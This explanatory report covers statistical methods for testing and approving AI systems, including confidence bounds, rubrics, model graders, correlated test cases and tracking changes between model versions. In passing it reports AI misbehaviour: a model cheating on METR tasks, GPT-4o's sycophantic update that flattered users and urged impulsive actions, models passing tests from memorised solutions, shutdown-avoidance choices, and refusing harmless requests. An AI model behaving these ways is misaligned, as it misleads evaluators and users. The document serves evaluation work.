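Item difficulties are estimated from earlier answers, and estimates based on last year's models may mislead about this year's. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 ways of predicting a model's full score from at most 50 items, two of them based on item response theory, on 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled those used for fitting, most methods beat a simple average over random items. The better of the two item response methods reduced the error by about 30%. A plain regression on random items reduced it by 37%, which suggests that careful selection of items contributes little.

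They then fitted the methods on weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones, as an examiner of new versions has to do. None of the existing methods consistently beat the simple average. A new method that corrects its predictions with the observed answers beat it, but only modestly. The simple average works equally well for familiar and unfamiliar models because it does not depend on earlier ones.

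Rankings appear to last longer than predicted scores. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes questions about Taiwan chosen to be near the passing margin for the models available on 24 August 2026. By 14 October, other companies had released stronger models. The questions still ranked the models correctly, and estimates for mid-range models stayed within 3 percentage points, but the difficulty band was no longer centred on the strongest models.

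*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Examiners keep some *anchor items* in every period and use them to find two numbers, A and B, that convert one period's difficulties to another's scale (new = A × old + B). Because the same conversion applies to every item, it corrects a shift or stretch of the whole scale but cannot show that one item has become easy, for example because a new model can use a calculator. *CurveShift* (2026) proposes a direct check for hard items. Researchers estimate each model's ability without those items, then test whether newer models succeed on them more often than that ability predicts.

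Zheng and colleagues avoid depending on old models by estimating question difficulty from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. The scale therefore doesn't change when models improve, although questions that are hard for students may not be hard for language models. The hardest question in the bank is only 1.44 units above the level of the average student, so the bank becomes less informative as models move well beyond that difficulty.

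The clinics could use an adaptive test as a quick monthly check for changes. They should base approval on a random sample of real messages, because that estimate does not depend on whether the new version resembles the old ones.

### Answer keys and faulty tests

Examiners can score a decision against a single right answer, a rubric, a panel's opinions or the decision's simulated consequences. The table shows how each method might apply to the man with the tight chest.

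| Scoring standard | How it would mark the assistant's reply |
|---|---|
| Single right answer | Correct if the class is "emergency", otherwise wrong |
| Rubric | Points for asking about breathlessness and for urgent advice, and a deduction for false reassurance |
| Agreement with a panel | Credit according to how many clinicians chose the same response |
| Outcome in simulation | Correct if the simulated patient comes to no harm |

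Questions with a single right answer can be marked quickly and consistently. Zheng and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions partly because graders would have marked open answers differently, adding noise to the item difficulties. But an answer key can be wrong, even in fields where right answers seem easy to define.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A system changes the code, and test cases check whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions. The share in the whole set is probably lower because the audit focused on tasks with many failures, but those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembered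 the original programmers' solution could pass a faulty test that a correct new solution would fail. Another OpenAI audit in 2026 found faulty test cases in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind.

Examiners can look for such errors by having experts check the cases that good systems fail most often. The experts should also check some of the cases that systems pass, or they will find only the errors that make systems look worse than they are.

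### Rubrics and model graders

A *rubric* lists criteria and the points for each, so it can give credit for a sensible question or a clear explanation. HealthBench, a large example that OpenAI published in May 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health. For these, 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 criteria for scoring the last reply in each conversation. Each criterion is worth from minus 10 to plus 10 points, and a reply's score is its total divided by the highest total it could have earned. OpenAI also published a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations and a version that uses only 34 criteria on which physicians had agreed.

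The points given for each criterion determine which failings a reply can make up for. Suppose a rubric for the man with the tight chest gives 8 points for sending him to emergency care, 5 for asking about breathlessness, 4 for explaining the danger and 3 for plain language. A reply that meets every criterion except the first earns 12 of 20 points, while "Call an ambulance now" earns 11, 8 for sending him to emergency care and 3 for plain language. The clinics could prevent this by making the first criterion compulsory, so that points for the others can't make up for missing it.

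Adding up scores can also hide a trade-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore raise its average on a set of mostly harmful requests by refusing more requests of all kinds. For the same reason, the clinics should set separate limits for missed emergencies and unnecessary alarms.

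HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, as the grader because marking by physicians would be too slow. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marks with physicians' marks on the agreed criteria and found that they matched about as well as physicians' marks matched each other. This is encouraging, but physicians often disagreed, so the standard is modest. The comparison was also not independent, since HealthBench tests OpenAI's own models. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which models used as judges preferred the answers of models similar to themselves. If the grader and the assistant get the same fact about asthma wrong, the grader will mark the assistant's mistake as correct.

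Examiners can correct for this without having physicians mark everything. Suppose a model grader marks 3,600 of the assistant's decisions and finds 5% unacceptable. Physicians then mark a random 200, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. On those 200, the grader finds 6% unacceptable and the physicians find 9%. The grader is too lenient by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 3,600 is 8%. Zhang and colleagues use the same correction to predict benchmark scores. The correction only works if examiners choose the 200 at random, and the estimate is more precise when the grader agrees more closely with the physicians.

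### Agreement with a panel

A *script concordance test* scores decisions on which experienced clinicians reasonably differ. Candidates read a short case, a possible explanation and a new fact, and rate how the fact changes the likelihood of the explanation, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers the same questions first. Candidates get full credit for the panel's most common answer and partial credit for others, in proportion to how many experts chose them.

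Suppose the possible explanation is a heart attack, and the new fact is that the tightness eased after the man used his inhaler. Of 15 clinicians, 8 choose −1, 5 choose 0, 1 chooses −2 and 1 chooses +1. An answer of −1 then scores 1 point, 0 scores 5/8, −2 and +1 score 1/8 each, and +2 scores nothing.

Liam McCoy and his colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten language models and published the results in NEJM AI in 2025. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 68%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but scored below senior residents and experienced physicians. The models also chose the extreme ratings too often, which the researchers interpreted as overconfidence. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the test measures a model's judgment of how far a new fact should move an opinion, which an answer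 key misses.

Where panels seldom choose extreme answers, scoring by agreement with a panel lets a candidate gain marks by avoiding those answers, regardless of the clinical case. Someone who always answered 0 would get 5/8 on the question above without reading it. The models' low scores may therefore partly reflect how they use the scale rather than how they reason. This scoring also treats the panel as right by definition, so a candidate gets no credit for noticing something that all 15 clinicians overlooked.

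### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Scoring by outcome can reward a lucky decision. Suppose 100 men send the same message about a tight chest, and 5 of them are having heart attacks. Scored by outcome, an assistant that tells them all to wait is right 95 times, and one that sends them all to hospital is right 5 times. But if missing a heart attack does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary trip, the first assistant does as much harm as 500 unnecessary trips, and the second as much as 95. The second assistant makes the better decision every time, because nobody could tell from the messages which men were having heart attacks.

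Graders find it hard to ignore a decision's outcome once they know it. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the same decision worse when they learned it had turned out badly. Examiners who use real incidents as scenarios should therefore give graders only the information the system had at the time.

The Michigan driving tests show that a good outcome can hide a poor decision. Autoware never collided when another vehicle drifted into its lane, so it passed that test, but its safety margins were aggressive in 51% of cases. It failed the test of left turns across traffic because it collided in some cases (under 3%), although its margins were aggressive in only 10%. If the examiners had scored aggressive margins instead of collisions, Autoware would have done better on the left turns than on the lane drifts. Liu and colleagues count thin margins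 as a fault even without a crash. They also count excessive caution, because hard braking can cause the car behind to hit the automated one. Autoware overreacted to about four in five cut-ins and passed that test as well.

Simulation reduces the effect of luck because examiners can replay a decision many times with different consequences and average the results. The average is a good measure of the decision if the simulator gets the probabilities right, and if the score counts every harm that matters and credits only success that the system achieved by permitted means.

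METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' abilities, ran into this last problem in June 2026. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate from the same tasks was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated. METR had warned in May that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its tasks, so the higher estimate would have been doubtful even without the cheating. An examiner can publish both estimates, but a decision to approve a model requires a single rule for counting runs in which it cheated.

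## How much does a passed sample prove?

Suppose the clinics freeze one version of the assistant and test it on 299 of last year's messages, drawn at random, and physicians find every decision acceptable. The observed failure rate is zero, but a system that gets one message in 500 wrong would also pass all 299 more often than not. The clinics therefore need to know how high the true failure rate could be.

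### The bound after a perfect result

If the true failure rate is p, the assistant handles one random message acceptably with probability 1 − p, and n independent messages with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a perfect result becomes. The 95% *upper confidence bound* is the failure rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

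The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. For 299 passes, the exact bound is 0.997%.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Messages needed with no failures | Messages needed if one failure is allowed | Marking time with no failures, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 5 hours |
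| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 2,500 hours |

The clinics have to choose between the second and third columns before they see any results. If they planned for 299 messages and added 174 more only after a failure, they would be giving the assistant a second chance to pass, and the true confidence would be below 95%.

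The 95% describes how reliable the method is. Among many systems that fail exactly 1% of the time, about 95% would fail at least one of the 299 messages, and about 5% would pass them all. The 95% does not mean that this assistant has a 95% probability of failing less than 1% of the time, because that probability also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test. A Bayesian calculation gives that probability by updating a stated prior belief with the results. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, 298 passes with no failures would bring the probability to 95%.

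Requiring a perfect score can also fail a good assistant. One that errs on one message in 1,000 has a tenth of the error rate the clinics allow, yet it would get at least one of the 299 wrong about 26% of the time. A larger sample that allows a few failures would fail good assistants less often, but it takes longer to mark.

Published evaluations of language models often use a different interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the *standard error*, which measures how much a score would typically vary between samples. For right-or-wrong answers it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share correct, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of s. If every answer is correct, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point.

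*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects to this method for small samples. In simulated tests with known true scores and 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. It says exact intervals, which use the same reasoning as the bound above, are usually wider than necessary, though that is the safer error when approving a system. The paper accepts the usual method for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but even 3,000 passes without a failure would give an interval of zero width. For a system that rarely fails, the number of failures matters as well as the number of questions.

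### What the clinics have to assume

The 1% bound applies to messages like those in the sample, in the same proportions. If possible emergencies make up 1% of messages, a random sample of 299 will include about three. Three passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, so the overall bound gives almost no assurance about emergencies. To support the same claim about possible emergencies, the clinics would need 299 of them, which would mean searching about 30,000 old messages.

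The scoring also has to be accurate. If the physicians notice only half of the assistant's bad decisions, the rate of noticed failures is half the true rate, and 299 apparent passes support only the claim that the true failure rate is below 2%.

The version must stay the same throughout the test. If the assistant fails on message 150 and the supplier repairs it, the 149 earlier passes belong to a different version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even in ordinary software, a repair can introduce a new fault. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by it.

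Even if all the assumptions hold, a failure rate just under 1% may be too high. If the clinics receive 200 messages a day, that rate would mean nearly two wrong decisions a day on average. At a rate of 0.01%, they could expect one wrong decision about every 50 days.

### Repeated runs and new scenarios

Because a language model's output is partly random, examiners may run each scenario several times. The repeated runs take little extra work if one answer key can score them all. But if the assistant always handles a given message in the same way, the second and third runs add no information, and 100 scenarios run three times still count as only 100 tests. If the assistant passes them all, the results support only the claim that its failure rate is below 3%, however often the clinics repeat the scenarios.

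Miller divides the uncertainty in a score into two parts. *Between-scenario variance* is the spread in how likely the system is to succeed on different scenarios. *Within-scenario variance* is the average spread between runs of the same scenario. With n independent scenarios and k runs of each,

error variance = between-scenario variance / n + within-scenario variance / (n × k)

More runs per scenario reduce only the second term, while more scenarios reduce both. In Miller's example, the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. These values give the following standard errors for 600 runs.

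| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 2.0 percentage points |
| 300 | 2 | 2.4 percentage points |
| 100 | 6 | 3.3 percentage points |
| 20 | 30 | 6.7 percentage points |

With 100 scenarios, even unlimited runs would not bring the standard error below 2.9 points. For the same reason, adding new cases to a medical examination improves it more than adding a second examiner.

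Examiners can sometimes remove the within-scenario variance without repeating scenarios. If the assistant answers with a single letter and the supplier discloses the model's probability for each letter, the clinics can use the probability of the correct letter as the score. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In the example above, a model at temperature zero would always give its more probable answer, so each question would have a success rate of either 0 or 1. The between-question variance would triple to 1/4, and no number of repeats could reduce it. Changing the temperature also creates a different version, so the clinics would be examining a system that their patients do not use.

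*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the performance across the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can establish benchmark accuracy as precisely as the examiners like. Examiners need generalized accuracy to approve a system, because future patients will not send the same 299 messages.

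Keller and colleagues tested their methods on results from 22 language models. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes their work, shows that the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. A statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. The statistical model requires more assumptions but helps examiners check some of them.

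### Scenarios that fail together

The bound also assumes that each scenario gives independent evidence. Suppose the clinics write ten emergencies and have a language model reword each one 30 times. They have 300 messages, but an assistant that misunderstands one emergency may fail on most of its 30 versions. Most of ChatGPT Health's errors on dangerous cases, for example, came from the asthma case.

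Survey statisticians measure this effect with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scenarios in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. The scenarios count as independent when ρ is 0, and each group counts as a single scenario when ρ is 1. With 30 versions of each emergency and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 300 messages provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones. As a rough estimate, passing all of them would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 14%.

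In real tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for related questions can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. But on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger, so related questions do not always fail together.

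Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect using school mathematics problems generated from templates. Across repeated samples of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide as with 100, but they contained the true score only about half the time.

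Examiners can plan for this if they know ρ from earlier results. In Qiu's mathematics tests, ρ was about 0.74, and widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect raised their coverage to between 93% and 98% in the samples drawn from fewer templates. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with ρ about 0.04, but forty tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

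An examiner can't reliably estimate ρ from a test with only a few groups. Qiu tried a standard method that resamples whole groups from the results. For the programming tasks, its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, since a single group gives no information about how groups differ. The clinics can avoid most of the problem by drawing patients at random and using one message from each.

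### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two systems can have the same average score but different patterns of failure. Suppose assistant A has a 90% chance of classifying any message correctly on each run, while assistant B is always right on 90% of messages and always wrong on the other 10%. Over five independent runs, A is right at least once on practically every message but right all five times on only 59%, while B is right all five times on 90% of messages and never right on the rest.

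A and B carry the same average risk for a patient who sends one message, but the remedies are different. The clinics could run A five times and use the most common answer, which would be right about 99% of the time if each message had only one possible wrong answer. This would not help with B, because B repeats its mistakes. But B's failures are easy to reproduce, which helps the supplier find their cause.

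Real models can show both patterns. NIST reports that a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about small data tables and the other about logical fallacies. The models' performance on the table questions was more consistent between runs than on the fallacy questions, but varied more between questions.

To claim that the assistant gets a particular message right every time, the clinics would have to test that message separately. They would have to run it 299 times without a failure to support a failure rate below 1%. Success in at least one of several attempts is also hard to measure. Qiu's widened intervals worked for single attempts, but when the score counted success in any of 16 attempts, they contained the true value only 76% of the time for problems from ten templates.

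### Failures too rare to find by testing

Halving the failure rate to be demonstrated doubles the sample required, so very low rates soon become impractical to demonstrate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the calculation to driverless cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. To show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death.

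RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to drive the required distance. Developers could not change the software in that time without restarting the test. If the test plan allowed for one death and one occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. This calculation applies to deaths in ordinary driving. Examiners can shorten the test by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, if the simulation is accurate.

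Safety requirements for aircraft are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation and explain why so strict a limit can make sense. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one test unit, the first failure would take over a million years to appear on average. With 10,000 units, it would take 114 years. A single failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take longer.

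Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system made one decision a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall to 1.3 years. They thought the exception was of little use for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. It is more relevant to the clinics' assistant, because many copies can process old messages at once. But they add that somebody has to decide whether each output is correct. To support a failure rate below one in a million, the clinics would need about 3 million random messages, which would take 41 years to accumulate at 200 a day. Physicians would need 250,000 hours to mark the decisions.

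Finding and repairing faults does not solve the problem, because the remaining faults seldom appear. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a military command system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. That time increased less than fourfold, while total testing time increased nearly twelvefold.

Adding a second system as a check also helps less than it might seem. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately built programs can fail together because some inputs are harder for both. If two assistants each get 1% of messages wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.01% of messages. But suppose 10% of messages are hard, and each assistant fails on 9.1% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Each still fails on 1% overall, but both are wrong on about 0.08%, eight times as many as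 if their errors were independent. This is true even if chance alone decides which assistant fails on a particular hard message.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, although another part of the standard recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

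### Adding evidence from before the test

Examiners usually have some evidence about a system before they test it. The supplier may have used careful methods, and engineers may have inspected the system or proved that part of it is correct. Bayesian methods can combine such evidence with test results, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a test adds little when the required failure rate is very low.

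They first consider an observer with no prior knowledge. After the system has run for some period without a failure, this observer should give it only an even chance of lasting as long again. By the same reasoning, once the assistant has passed 299 messages, it has roughly an even chance of handling the next 299 without a failure. To reach an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would have to watch the system run for a billion hours without one. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours and wants an even chance of a million must essentially believe in the million-hour figure before testing.

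A supplier's record does not easily justify such a belief. If all ten of its previous products met the requirement, and the observer began with no opinion about its methods, the next one has an 11/12 chance of meeting it, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation also requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few experts can honestly supply them all. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, the assessor states only a partial belief about the failure rate. The calculation then uses the least favourable complete set of probabilities consistent with that belief.

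Suppose the clinics have a confidence of c, before testing, that the assistant fails on at most 0.01% of messages. They want to claim a rate of at most 0.1%. The calculation has three steps:

1. It places all the confidence c at exactly 0.01%, the worst rate in the range that the clinics already believe in.
2. It places the remaining 1 − c just above 0.1%, where the claim is false but a long run of passes is as likely as possible.
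3. It updates both parts with the results. After n passes, the confidence in the claim is at least

c × 0.9999ⁿ / (c × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − c) × 0.999ⁿ)

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 0.01% | Passes needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | none |

With 50% prior confidence, the clinics need more than the 2,995 passes in the ordinary calculation, but the result is an actual probability. Strong prior confidence greatly reduces the number of passes needed, and at 95% the clinics need no testing. The method prevents them from making overly favourable assumptions about the rest of their prior belief, but it does not protect them if their stated confidence is wrong. To justify 90% confidence, they would need evidence about this kind of system, beyond a supplier's assurance.

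The method doesn't avoid the classical limit either. If the clinics were already 90% confident that the rate was at most one in a million, 2,995 passes would guarantee them hardly any more confidence, because that is too few to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one slightly higher.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous cases

Examiners may learn more from each test if they record how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each input's *elicitation probability*, the probability that it will produce a specified bad output. An input with a 1% chance of producing a bad output will usually not produce one in a single run. The paper uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of inputs to forecast the highest probability in a much larger sample.

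Suppose the clinics test many possible emergencies, measure the probability that the assistant classifies each as routine, and find that the worst message in 100 typically has a probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and expect the highest scores to lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the sample size. In this example, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, as the sample grows from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the worst message in 10,000 has a probability of 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 has 13%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample.

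The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on several of the company's models, mainly with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried for this kind of forecast, it was that close 72% of the time.

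A factor of ten is a wide margin for an approval, since it separates a 1% risk from a 10% risk, and some forecasts were off by much more. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average error in the probabilities themselves was under 2 percentage points, so these misses mostly concerned tiny probabilities.

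For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the inputs. Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose options such as avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. When no test input had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average.

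The forecasts assume that later inputs come from the same population as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the system. They also compared their forecasts with samples of at most 100,000 distinct inputs, so their results do not show that the line stays straight for millions or billions. The clinics' sample might contain no sign of a fault that affects one message in 50,000, such as a medication list failing during a particular kind of emergency. A line fitted to the ten worst messages in 1,000 would then not predict the fault.

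Measuring the probabilities can also take a lot of computing. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computing but misses other wordings of the same instructions. When they sampled complete answers instead, they needed 100 or 500 for each request. The clinics could measure the probability with less computing if the assistant answered with a single letter, but not if it asked questions or used tools first.

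If the clinics forecast that the worst message in 100,000 would probably have a 13% chance of a dangerous classification, they would have a reason to withhold approval even after a perfect result on 1,000 messages. A favourable forecast is weaker support for approval, because it depends on the trend continuing beyond the cases they tested.

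## How much can an update change, and how is a new version compared with the old?

A thousand passes are evidence about one version of the clinics' assistant, and the supplier will replace that version within a month. How well the old results apply to the new version depends partly on how much updates tend to change a system's behavior, which researchers have measured in several systems.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

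In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In one task, they asked the models whether a number was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Those figures come from the revised paper. In the first draft, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that GPT-4's default guess had changed and that it had not lost an ability.

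Chen and his co-authors then added 500 composite numbers and still found a large drop. The two results are compatible because the composites were different. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30. The revised paper drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of those have such a factor. A model that detects small factors and otherwise answers "prime" would do well on the revised paper's composites and fail on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The June version's 51.1% is about what a model would score on the balanced set by always giving the same answer.

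The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the drop therefore came from how the two versions responded to that instruction. This supports the distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor draw between a model's capability and its behaviour. But the clinics would still get worse answers, because their instructions stay the same when the supplier changes the model.

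The choice of sample matters for the clinics too. If their examination contained only emergencies, an update that made the assistant send everyone to hospital would look like a perfect improvement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can run many checks on an update and still miss a serious change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update the company released on 24 and 25 April to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

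OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality had generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No test that could delay a release measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' vague warning against good test results, and it released the update.

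After two days of monitoring, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as it wanted. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test also counted those ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to please people even when that made it less helpful. OpenAI now says that it will block a release based on testers' judgement even when the measurements look good. That is sensible, but testers will sometimes dislike a harmless change, and the company will have to decide which complaints to act on.

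### A different model in the same agent

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an agent that checks scientific hypotheses, such as whether a particular gene regulates an immune signal. A language model designs statistical tests, runs them on existing data, and decides whether the results support the hypothesis. The researchers wanted the agent to confirm at most 10% of false hypotheses. They measured this rate on data they had shuffled so that no real relationship remained.

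| Results on the immune-signal benchmark | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses that the agent confirmed | 8.2% | 78.0% |
| True hypotheses that the agent confirmed | 58.0% | 83.5% |

An examiner using only true hypotheses would have recorded the move from Sonnet to Haiku as a large improvement. On a second benchmark, the false-positive rate rose much less, from 10.3% to 23.0%. Huang and his co-authors were comparing models, not studying a supplier's update, and Haiku is the smaller of the two. But customers switch to smaller models to save money, and *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites the result as an example of what a single update can do.

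The software around the model also affected the results. The agent normally discards proposed tests that have too little to do with the hypothesis. When the researchers removed this step and kept Sonnet, the false-positive rate on the immune-signal benchmark rose from 8.2% to 34.0%.

### The same model in different software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to such a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

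| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model's best score is 62.7% in the first harness and 99.9% in the second, a gap of 37 points. These scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort. The effort setting makes a big difference in the first harness and hardly any in the second, so developers who test each change separately may misjudge their combined effect.

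An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every move and the oldest messages once the history grew long.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, in which the new model and the old one ran in different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. The clinics should therefore record every setting of the versions they compare.

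### Changes that nobody announces

Sometimes the customer does not know there are two versions to compare. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that the behaviour of two ChatGPT models, accessed through the same interface, changed dramatically between mid-August and early October. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a change between June and August in a model whose identifier stayed the same. One component of the bias it measured had halved while another had not moved, so a single summary score might have hidden the change. After such a change, a published evaluation may describe a system the company no longer serves, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out.

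Evaluators can also easily suspect an update where there was none. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause. That is possible, but a single repeat cannot rule out chance.

### New errors in better models

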